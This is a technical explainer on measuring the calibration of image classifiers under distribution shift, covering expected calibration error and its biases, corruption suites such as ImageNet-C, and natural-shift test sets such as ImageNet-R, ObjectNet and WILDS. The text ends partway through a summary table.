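# Synthetic image corruptions and natural distribution shifts as tests of calibration

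## Calibration, how it is measured, and what distribution shift does to it

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes and attaches a probability to each answer. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the answers are right. If a calibrated classifier labels 100 chest X-rays and gives each answer a probability of 0.8, about 80 of the answers are correct. Calibration matters when someone acts on the probability as well as the answer, such as when a clinic sends low-probability cases to a doctor.

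Calibration tends to get worse when a classifier meets images unlike those it was trained on. Researchers test this either by corrupting an ordinary test set by formula, adding noise or blur at set strengths, as in ImageNet-C, or by collecting images that differ naturally, such as those from a new scanner or another country, as in WILDS. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) observe in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that most recent studies of calibration under shift use only corrupted images. Whether those studies' conclusions also hold for new scanners and countries depends partly on what one measures.

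### From scores to confidence

The classifiers are neural networks. For each picture, a network computes one score per class, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.84, is its confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them.

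*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a perfectly calibrated classifier as one whose predictions with confidence *p* are correct with probability *p*, for every *p* between 0 and 1. A classifier is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident if its confidence is lower than its accuracy. This definition of calibration covers only the predicted class. Stricter definitions apply the same condition to the whole list of class probabilities.

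### Expected calibration error

No finite test set can check the condition at every value of *p*, because hardly any two pictures get exactly the same confidence. The usual workaround is to sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages within each bin. Let *n* be the number of predictions, *M* the number of bins, and *B<sub>m</sub>* the predictions in bin *m*. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then

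$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf is their mean confidence. Take a test set of 1,000 images that fall into three bins:

| Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
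| 200 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.05, so confidence differs from accuracy by five percentage points on average.

ECE does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) therefore also reports a signed ECE, which drops the absolute value. In the example, the signed ECE is −0.025 − 0.015 + 0.010 = −0.03, and the minus sign means that the classifier is mostly overconfident. Overconfidence is usually worse for safety, because people are less likely to double-check a prediction made with high confidence.

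The terms of the signed version sum to overall accuracy minus mean confidence (0.78 − 0.81 in the example), so the choice of bins does not affect it. But opposite errors cancel, so the 200 underconfident images offset part of the overconfidence in the other 800. A classifier could score zero while being wrong in both directions. Seligmann and colleagues found that this seldom happens in practice, because most models err in the same direction on nearly all their predictions, but they still report both the signed and unsigned versions. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measures the two directions separately, which gives 0.04 of overconfidence and 0.01 of underconfidence in the example. These add up to the ECE.

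### How far to trust an ECE figure

An estimated ECE can be too low or too high, for different reasons. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) distinguishes two sources of error, binning bias and statistical bias.

Binning bias comes from averaging inside a bin. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) gives an example in which half of a model's predictions have confidence 0.45 and are right 5% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.55 and are right 95% of the time. Each half is off by 0.40. If a single bin from 1/3 to 2/3 contains both halves, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.50, so the measured error is zero. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data and fixed bins, binned ECE can never exceed the true value.

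However, finite test sets bias the ECE estimate upward. Consider a perfectly calibrated classifier with 50 images in a bin at confidence 0.80. By chance, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.80 by about 0.045 on average. ECE uses the absolute value of these differences, so they don't cancel out, and the classifier gets an estimated ECE of several points even though its true calibration error is zero. With 5,000 images in the bin, the average difference shrinks to about 0.0045. Using more bins leaves fewer images in each, which increases this upward bias while reducing the downward bias from averaging within bins.

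Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the effects of this bias by simulating classifiers whose true calibration error they could compute. In their simulations, detecting a miscalibration of 2% took more than 10,000 images, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. The bias also changed which recalibration method looked best. For ten real networks, they compared which of three methods each version of ECE would select with the choice given by their best estimate of the true error. The usual version, with 15 bins of equal width, led to the same choice for three of the networks, and a version with more carefully chosen bins did so for seven. Bins holding equal numbers of images gave less biased estimates throughout.

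Calibration error remains hard to estimate in later work. Berta and colleagues used the outputs of real two-class classifiers to build test problems with a known calibration error. Most estimators that fit and score on the same data, as binned ECE does, overestimated the error on 69 to 98% of the draws. Their own bin-free estimator tends to underestimate it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that no estimator of the squared calibration error can be reliable on finite data without some assumption about the model.

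These problems are worse under shift because shifted test sets are often small. In the mammography data that Roschewitz and colleagues use, the test set from the original scanner has 52,975 images, while the one from a scanner called Senographe Pristina has 498. An ECE of 0.06 would be reliable on the larger set but could be mostly noise on the smaller one. Subtracting one ECE from the other does not cancel the bias, because the bias grows as true miscalibration shrinks, as Roelofs and colleagues found.

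### Scores that mix calibration with accuracy

Two other scores don't use bins. The Brier score takes the squared difference between the predicted probability of each class and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), sums over classes and averages over images. Some authors also divide by the number of classes, so Brier scores from different papers are not always on the same scale. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. Lower is better for both scores. Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

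ECE lacks that guarantee. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a classifier that always predicts the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about individual inputs. For example, suppose two classes are equally common. Classifier A always assigns each class a probability of 0.5, while classifier B always assigns 0.99 to its predicted class and is right 95% of the time.

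| | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| B: always 0.99, right 95% of the time | 0.04 | 0.098 | 0.240 |
| B with its confidence corrected to 0.95 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.199 |

A has the better ECE, even though it is useless. B does much better on the other two scores. Little of B's Brier score comes from miscalibration, since the last row shows that fully correcting its confidence only lowers the score from 0.098 to 0.095. The rest comes from the 5% of pictures that B gets wrong.

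This is a case of a general decomposition, which Ovadia and colleagues write as Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty is how varied the labels are (0.5 here), resolution is how well the predictions separate one case from another (0.405 for B), and reliability is the squared calibration gap (0.003). Log-likelihood splits similarly but is more sensitive to confident mistakes. Of B's 0.240, about 0.041 is miscalibration, because a probability of 0.01 on the correct class adds a loss of 4.6 each time it occurs.

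The Brier score can rise on shifted images even if calibration has not worsened. Accuracy nearly always falls under shift, and this raises the score even when confidence falls by the same amount. Likewise, a method with a better Brier score may be more accurate rather than better calibrated. A claim about calibration that rests on either the Brier score or ECE alone therefore needs checking against the other.

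### Ordering errors is a separate matter

Often the user only wants to know which cases to pass to a person. In selective prediction, the classifier answers when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the classifier answers, and should raise accuracy on those cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) describe the upper limit on this accuracy in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* A classifier with 80% overall accuracy does best if it ranks all its errors below its correct answers in confidence. It then makes no errors at coverage up to 80%, and at 90% coverage its accuracy is 0.8/0.9, or 89%.

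The error-retention curve describes the same trade-off for the whole system, including the cases the model hands over. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) replace a model's predictions with the true labels, starting with the most uncertain, as if an infallible expert took over those cases. They plot the remaining error against the fraction of predictions retained. A smaller area under the curve is better. The area can shrink because the model makes fewer errors or because it ranks its errors as more uncertain, so it combines two properties, as the Brier score does, but it does not measure calibration.

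A classifier can rank its errors perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a classifier labels ten pictures, with confidence 0.99 on the eight it gets right and 0.97 on the two it gets wrong. The ordering is perfect, so handing over the two least confident cases removes both errors. But mean confidence is 0.986 and accuracy is 0.80, so with all ten pictures in one bin the ECE is 0.186, which is very poor. A second classifier gives all ten pictures a confidence of 0.80 and also gets eight right. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help find the two errors, and handing over two pictures at random removes 0.4 errors on average. The area under the retention curve is about 0.02 for the overconfident classifier and 0.10 for the calibrated one.

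Lowering every confidence without changing their order can therefore repair calibration without improving selective prediction. Rabanser and Papernot reach the same conclusion in theory and in experiments. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a model's scores separate two classes, also depends only on the order of the scores, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that it ignores calibration. So a study of shift that reports only retention curves or ROC areas doesn't show whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

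### What distribution shift changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training pictures and the process that produces the pictures a classifier meets later. Textbooks divide it by which part of the relation between images and labels has changed:

- **Covariate shift**: the images look different, but the right label for any given image is the same. A new scanner is the standard example.
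- **Label shift**: the classes become more or less common, while images within each class look as they did before. A screening programme sees far fewer sick patients than a specialist clinic.
- **Concept shift**: the same image now has a different right label, for instance because a second hospital grades disease by a stricter standard.

Blurring a photograph of a dog changes the image but not its label or the number of dogs in the dataset, so Ovadia and colleagues class such corruptions as covariate shift. Natural shifts rarely change only the inputs. In four of the eight image datasets that Roschewitz and colleagues assembled, class frequencies change along with the scanner, population, place or type of picture. Both the inputs and the class frequencies also change in the tabular weather data of Malinin and colleagues, who trained models on tropical, dry and mild climates and tested them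 on snowy and polar ones. Accuracy at predicting the type of precipitation fell from 67% to 45%, and the share of the most common class fell from 38% to 30%.

The distinction matters for calibration because label shift can ruin it without changing how any image looks. Suppose a classifier is calibrated in a clinic where half the patients are sick, and it gives a patient a 0.8 probability of disease, or odds of 4 to 1. In a population where only 10% are sick, the odds drop by a factor of nine, to 4 to 9, and the true probability is 0.31, but the classifier still outputs 0.8. When it calls a patient healthy with confidence 0.8, it is now underconfident, because the true probability is 0.97. Label shift can therefore make the same model overconfident on some predictions and underconfident on others, which makes signed ECE misleading.

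Under covariate shift the error is usually overconfidence, because confidence falls less than accuracy. If accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.60 while mean confidence drops only from 0.93 to 0.80, signed ECE goes from −0.03 to −0.20. The usual explanation is based on how networks are trained. Guo and colleagues note that once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 1, which widens the gaps between logits. The training set contains no unfamiliar pictures, so nothing in training narrows the gaps for them. A blurred or foreign picture still produces features that favour some class, often the wrong one, and softmax converts the gap into a high probability. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that most of their digit classifiers stayed highly confident even on images that were not digits. This overconfidence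 is only a tendency of networks trained in the ordinary way, and its size depends on the network. Roschewitz and colleagues found in 2025 that classifiers built on large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch.

### Four standard methods

Most studies of calibration under shift compare some version of the following methods.

*Temperature scaling* divides all the logits by one constant, the temperature, chosen to minimise negative log-likelihood on held-out images. With a temperature of 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63 while the predicted class stays the same. In 2017, Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, from 16.5% to 1.3%. They assumed that the held-out and test images came from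 the same source, which is not true under distribution shift.

A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks, typically five to ten, that start from different random weights and train independently. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities. The networks' predictions tend to conflict on unfamiliar pictures, and averaging them lowers the confidence.

*Monte Carlo dropout* gets a similar effect from a single network. Dropout switches off random units at each step of training. With Monte Carlo dropout, the user also leaves it on at test time, runs each picture through the network several times and averages the results.

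*Variational inference* replaces each weight of the network with a probability distribution, often a bell curve with its own mean and width. Training fits these distributions to approximate the posterior, the range of weights that remain plausible given the data. The network then classifies a picture by averaging the predictions from several sets of weights drawn from these distributions.

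## How corruption suites and natural-shift test sets are made

Many corruption suites (test sets of images damaged by formula) and natural-shift sets are meant for classifiers trained on one of two standard collections, ImageNet or CIFAR-10. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen tools, and 50,000 validation photographs that researchers use as a test set. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, with 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, each 32 pixels wide.

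### Corrupting an existing test set

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of damage to the ImageNet validation photographs. Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies of the set, or 3.75 million images. The types fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in dim light; shot noise, which arises because light comes in discrete particles; and impulse noise, the scattered coloured dots that bit errors can cause.
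- Blur: an unfocused lens, frosted glass, a camera in quick motion, and a camera moving rapidly towards the object (zoom blur).
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic distortion (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Gaussian noise has the simplest recipe. The program first rescales every colour value from the usual range of 0 to 255 to a range of 0 to 1. For each of the three colour values of each pixel, it draws a random number *ε* from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies it by a constant *c*, and adds the result to the colour value. It then cuts off anything below 0 or above 1 and scales back:

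$$x' = 255 \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{x}{255} + c\,\varepsilon,\; 0,\; 1\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Severity enters only through *c*. YAMLE, a software library whose corruption module adapts the code that Hendrycks and Dietterich published, uses these values:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* for ImageNet-sized pictures | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
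| *c* for 32-pixel pictures, as in CIFAR-10-C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If a pixel's red value is 200 and the random draw is exactly 1, the red value on an ImageNet-sized picture rises to about 220 at severity 1 and 246 at severity 3. At severity 5 it would pass the upper limit, so it is clipped to 255. At that severity, about 19% of the colour values in a mid-grey area end up at 0 or 255.

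The table also shows that the same severity number means different amounts of corruption in the two suites. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C (0.10) is weaker, pixel for pixel, than severity 2 in ImageNet-C (0.12). JPEG compression differs even more. Its quality setting runs from 25 down to 7 in ImageNet-C and from 80 down to 40 in CIFAR-10-C, so the harshest compression in CIFAR-10-C is milder than the gentlest in ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C's 32-pixel pictures have much less detail to lose, though, so the milder settings don't make it the easier suite. Because the settings differ, neither ECE at a given severity nor the curve of ECE against severity can be compared directly between the suites.

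The severity numbers 1 to 5 only rank versions of the same corruption type, so they are not a common scale across types. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

Some other corruptions need more than arithmetic on single pixels. For fog, the program generates a random cloud texture for each photograph and mixes it in. For frost, it overlays a random crop from one of a few photographs of real frost. Hendrycks and Dietterich added this randomness because real fog and frost vary at any given intensity.

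CIFAR-10-C applies the same types of corruption to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Its download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), describes one file per corruption type, in which the first 10,000 images are the test set at severity 1 and the last 10,000 are the same images at severity 5. All the corruption files share one label file. CIFAR-10-C stores raw pixel values, whereas ImageNet-C stores lightly compressed JPEGs, so an ImageNet-C image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG artifacts. A researcher who generates ImageNet-C from code without saving the images as JPEGs therefore tests on slightly different images from one who downloads them.

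A corruption suite consists of damaged copies of the images in an existing test set, so the objects, backgrounds, labels and class frequencies stay the same. If ECE rises from 0.03 on the clean set to 0.12 at severity 4, a different mix of classes or harder scenes therefore can't be the reason. The 75 corrupted copies of the validation set in ImageNet-C all show the same 50,000 scenes, so averaging over them does little to make up for an unrepresentative original. A study that fits a temperature on part of the ImageNet validation set also has to leave the corrupted copies of those images out of its test, or it will test the classifier on scenes used to tune it.

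### Why two corruption averages may not be comparable

Hendrycks and Dietterich made four extra corruption types, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturate (more or less vivid colours). They intended these for developing and checking new methods, because tuning a model on the 15 test types would make it look more robust than it is. They also discouraged training on any of the 15.

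Researchers often treat the extra types as part of the test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts 19 types in ImageNet-C and estimates performance at each severity from 100,000 images sampled across all of them. The CIFAR-10-C loader in pytorch-ood, a Python library, lists Gaussian blur, saturate and spatter among the standard types, so a study that loops over the whole list includes them. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) reports 19 types but names only the standard 15. Other calibration studies average over 16 or 17 types. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used 38 corruptions, some from outside ImageNet-C.

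The choice of corruption types can reverse a comparison between methods. Suppose method A averages an ECE of 0.100 on the standard 15 types and 0.050 on the four extra ones. Its average over all 19 is (15 × 0.100 + 4 × 0.050)/19, or 0.089. Method B, in another paper, averages 0.095 on the standard 15. A reader who compares 0.089 with 0.095 will prefer A, although B has the lower average ECE on the 15 types that both papers used. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020), in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, compared their training method on corrupted images with baselines from the benchmark of Ovadia and colleagues. Such comparisons are sound only if both methods are tested on the same corruption types and severities.

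In YAMLE's code, the saturate corruption reduces an image's colour saturation to 30% and 10% of the original at severities 1 and 2, but multiplies it by 2, 5 and 20 at severities 3 to 5. A curve of ECE against severity that includes this type therefore mixes the effects of removing colour at low severities and intensifying it at high ones.

Even over the same list of corruption types, an average depends on how hard and easy types are weighted. For accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for difficulty with corruption error, which is the sum of a classifier's error rates over the five severities of one type, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet on brightness changes and 89% as many on glass blur, and its mean corruption error over the 15 types is 76.7%. A plain average of ECE doesn't adjust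 for difficulty, so the few types on which a classifier is worst calibrated can dominate it. Results for each type are more informative than the mean, and they let readers recompute the average over the types used in another study.

### New test pictures for ImageNet classifiers

To make a natural-shift test set, someone has to find or take new pictures and then label them. Four of the most common sets reuse ImageNet's classes, so researchers can test an existing ImageNet classifier on them without retraining it.

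Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made ImageNetV2 for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), trying to change only the pictures. They collected photographs from Flickr, which they identify as ImageNet's source, and took only those uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They gave workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the original labelling instructions. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidates for a class and picked those that showed it. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The grids also included original validation photographs, whose average selection frequency was 0.71.

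Recht and colleagues sampled three versions of the new set from the same pool of candidates, each with ten photographs for every one of the 1,000 classes:

| Version of ImageNetV2 | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The labels of all three versions were checked by hand, so the 14-point spread comes from how readily people recognise the object, not from mislabelled pictures. The main results use MatchedFrequency, the version closest to the original. Because a classifier's accuracy differs so much between the versions, its ECE will probably differ too, so a calibration study should name the version it uses. The 12-point drop on MatchedFrequency is itself open to dispute. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo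 and colleagues, 2020) cites a reanalysis that corrected for sampling bias and estimated a drop of only 3.6%.

Recht and colleagues made a similar set for CIFAR-10 by drawing 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was taken. Two graduate students on the team labelled them. This set, CIFAR-10.1, is a natural counterpart to CIFAR-10-C, but Roelofs and colleagues estimate that it has too few pictures to detect small calibration errors reliably.

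Unlike ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R changes the style of the images. ImageNet's original annotators had instructions to collect photographs, not paintings or drawings. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues gathered 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys and video-game graphics. They searched mainly on Flickr, combining a class name with a style, as in "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers removed the false hits, and graduate students checked the remaining images.

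The researchers chose the 200 classes deliberately rather than sampling them at random from the 1,000. They preferred classes with many renditions, such as strawberries, to those with few, such as radiators. They also avoided near-identical classes such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, which annotators would struggle to tell apart in a drawing. This selection reduces label errors but also makes the classification task easier.

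The same paper introduced Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs in 100 ImageNet classes. The researchers found them on Flickr by adding the word "blurry" to the class name. The set can be compared with the blur group of ImageNet-C, where the damage is roughly the same kind but synthetic. Few natural sets have such a direct synthetic counterpart. With 1,000 images, the set can only show large calibration errors.

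ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a classifier got wrong. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) chose 200 classes and downloaded labelled pictures from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of plants and animals. They ran ten crops of each picture through two versions of ResNet-50, and discarded the picture if either network classified any crop correctly, or if either gave the correct class a probability above 0.15. They then limited each kind of mistake, such as taking a lynx for a Persian cat, to 15 examples, and hand-picked clear pictures of a single object. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the network filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated mistakes, and 80 went into the final set. The full set has 7,500 pictures, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of them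 correctly.

The two networks that did the filtering have an accuracy of zero on ImageNet-A by construction, so their ECE equals their average confidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier labels 10,000 pictures, each with confidence 0.90, and gets 1,000 wrong. On those 1,000 errors alone, its ECE is 0.90. Other classifiers don't fail on every picture, but the more their mistakes resemble ResNet-50's, the more overconfident they will appear. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet did little better than chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose steeply with accuracy on ImageNet.

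For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, rather than collecting pictures from the web. A phone app showed each worker which object to photograph, which room to put it in (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), which of 50 rotations to give it, and whether to photograph it from the top, the side or a 45-degree angle. The app picked these conditions at random to break the usual links between objects and their surroundings. For example, a chair may lie upside down on a bed instead of standing upright on a floor, as chairs usually do in ordinary datasets.

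The researchers collected 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000, in 313 classes. Many of the rejected photographs came from workers who didn't have the object and photographed a picture of it on a screen. Control over conditions is good but incomplete. Workers matched the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and a class with about 160 photographs can't cover all 600 combinations of 4 rooms, 3 viewpoints and 50 rotations. The objects are all household items that a person can move. In other respects, the set is easier than ImageNet, because the objects are mostly centred and rarely hidden.

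Only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes also exist in ImageNet. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports 18,574 photographs in those classes, which is the effective size of the test for an ImageNet classifier. The six classifiers that Barbu and colleagues tested lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy. The release terms forbid using the pictures to tune any model, which seems to rule out fitting a temperature on them. Each picture also has a one-pixel red border that makes copies easier to spot in training data, and users have to remove it before testing.

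### Sets that come with their own training data

DomainNet and the WILDS datasets include both training and test images. Researchers train a classifier on images from some sources and test it on images from others. Both sets use the same classes, so researchers don't need to match them to ImageNet's. But the results depend on how each study trains its classifier as well as on the test images.

*Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DomainNet, a dataset for studying how a classifier can adapt to a new kind of picture. It covers 345 classes in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, photographs, sketches, and quick drawings from the online game Quick, Draw! For the first five styles, the researchers searched image search engines for each class name together with a style, and downloaded 1.2 million pictures. Twenty annotators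 spent about 2,500 hours removing wrong results, and the researchers kept only the 423,500 pictures that two annotators both accepted. The game supplied another 172,500 drawings, exactly 500 per class. The total is about 596,000, although a table in the paper gives 569,010.

In DomainNet, the relative frequencies of the classes change with the style. Every class has 500 quick drawings, but in the other styles the number of images per class depends on what the search engines returned and the annotators accepted. A classifier trained on photographs and tested on quick drawings is therefore subject to label shift as well as a change in style, and both may contribute if its calibration gets worse.

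WILDS collects ten datasets from real applications, in which the shift is one that a deployed system would meet. Four of them are image-classification tasks that calibration studies often use:

- iWildCam has about 203,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, in 182 classes, most of them animal species. The test pictures come from cameras at new locations, with different backgrounds, vegetation and lighting. The mix of species changes too.
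- FMoW (Functional Map of the World) has about 142,000 satellite images in 62 classes of building or land use, such as airports and crop fields. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later. Researchers also compare results between world regions.
- Camelyon17 has about 456,000 small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the classifier decides whether each contains tumour tissue. The training slides come from three hospitals and the test slides from another. Slides from different hospitals differ in staining, scanners and patients.
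- RxRx1 has about 126,000 microscope images of human cells, and the classifier has to tell which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. The test images come from new experimental batches. The treatments are the same, but small differences in laboratory conditions alter how the cells look.

Part of a natural shift's effect can come from one type of layer in the network. Seligmann and colleagues found that much of the loss in performance on Camelyon17's test hospital came from batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the values inside a network using averages stored during training. Those averages may not suit slides from another hospital. For this reason, Seligmann and colleagues considered the dataset less useful for comparing methods and tested only some of their methods on it. Poor calibration reported on Camelyon17 may therefore reflect batch normalisation more than the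 method being tested.

In these datasets, several things change at once, as they do in real deployments. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues built StreetView StoreFronts to separate them. It contains pictures of shop fronts in 20 types of business. Its 200,000 training images were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set has 10,000 images and changes one condition: the year (2017 or 2018), the country (France) or the camera (an older system). This gives almost as much control as a corruption suite without altering any pixels. However, the researchers could keep each copy of the data for only 30 days, which makes the experiment hard to repeat. Among other natural tests, a benchmark on diabetic eye disease varies the country and patient population, and the Shifts challenge of Malinin and colleagues varies the weather and climate.

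### When the test leaves out some of the classes

An ImageNet classifier divides its probability among 1,000 classes, but ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each contain only 200 of them, and ObjectNet contains 113. Whoever tests the classifier on these sets has to decide what to do with the probability it gives to the absent classes, and this choice directly affects ECE.

Suppose a classifier gives 0.60 to its answer, 0.15 to other classes in the test and 0.25 to classes that are absent. With the full softmax, its confidence is 0.60. The alternative is to delete the logits of the absent classes first and apply the softmax to the rest. If *S* is the set of classes in the test and *p<sub>k</sub>* the original probability of class *k*, the new probability is

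$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}$$

In the example, the sum is 0.75 and confidence rises to 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. Neither the network nor the picture has changed.

If the classifier assigns these same probabilities to 100 pictures and is right on 70 of them, it is underconfident by 0.10 with the full softmax and overconfident by 0.10 with the restricted one. The ECE is the same, but the signed ECE changes from +0.10 to −0.10, so two studies that used different softmaxes would draw opposite conclusions about the direction of the error. If the classifier were right on 78 pictures, its ECE would be 0.18 with the full softmax and 0.02 with the restricted one.

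Restriction can also change the answer. Suppose the classifier gives 0.50 to an absent class, 0.30 to one test class and 0.20 to another. Under the full softmax, its answer is certain to be wrong, with confidence 0.50. Under the restricted softmax, it picks the first test class with confidence 0.60 and may be right. If the remaining 0.50 were split evenly among five test classes, each would rise from 0.10 to 0.20, so confidence would fall from 0.50 to 0.20. Restriction never lowers confidence in an answer that stays the same, but its overall effect on ECE depends on how often the classifier's first choice is an absent class. A third option is to choose the best answer among the test classes but report its original probability. This gives the same accuracy as the restricted softmax, with lower confidence.

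Most published evaluations restrict the classes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* limits predictions on ImageNet-R to its 200 classes. Earlier, when Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A, one of their two filter networks similarly used 200 of its 1,000 logits. Calibration studies commonly select the relevant 200 logits before computing ECE on either set. For ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues report accuracy on the 113 shared classes, but a calibration study also needs to specify whether the probabilities add up to 1 over those classes or over all 1,000.

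The in-distribution baseline needs to cover the same classes as the shifted test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an error rate of 23.9% for ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet validation set. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues report 7.9% on ImageNet-200, the part of that set with ImageNet-R's 200 classes, and 63.9% on ImageNet-R itself. Measured from the matched baseline, the shift raises the error by 56 percentage points. Measured from the full validation set, the increase would appear to be only 40 points, because the 200-class task is much easier. Taori and colleagues use matched subsets for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A for the same reason. Comparing ECE against an unmatched baseline would likewise mix the effect of the shift with the effect of having fewer classes.

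Baselines matched to the classes in a shifted test set are small, because ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class. The baseline has 10,000 photographs for ImageNet-R's 200 classes and 5,650 for the 113 classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. In temperature scaling, the best temperature for all 1,000 classes on held-out ImageNet photographs is generally not the best for 200, so a study that fits the temperature on 1,000 classes and tests on 200 may report an error that comes partly from this mismatch. For a given temperature, dividing the logits before or after removing the absent classes gives the same result.

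Some test sets have broader classes than ImageNet. Taori and colleagues include two sets of video frames whose labels cover 30 and 24 groups of ImageNet classes. With such labels, the measured confidence also depends on how the evaluation combines the network's class probabilities. If a classifier gives 0.40 to each of two dog breeds and the label is only "dog", adding the probabilities gives a confidence of 0.80, while taking the maximum gives 0.40.

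The right softmax depends on what the study is meant to find out. A deployed classifier with 1,000 classes has no advance information about which of them will never appear, so the full softmax is closer to what its users would see. The restricted softmax assumes this information is available, and it keeps absent classes from obscuring the effect of the new style or viewpoint. The problem doesn't arise with ImageNet-C, which contains all 1,000 classes. A fair comparison of calibration on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R therefore uses only the corrupted pictures from ImageNet-R's 200 classes, and the same softmax for both datasets. Otherwise, part of the difference between the results comes from the change of task.

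### The sets side by side

The sizes for DomainNet and the four WILDS datasets include training images. The other sizes include only test images, and those for the two corruption suites cover the standard 15 corruption types.

| Set | Images | Classes | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 × 75 | 1,000 | Noise, blur, weather effects, digital damage | Scenes, labels, class frequencies |
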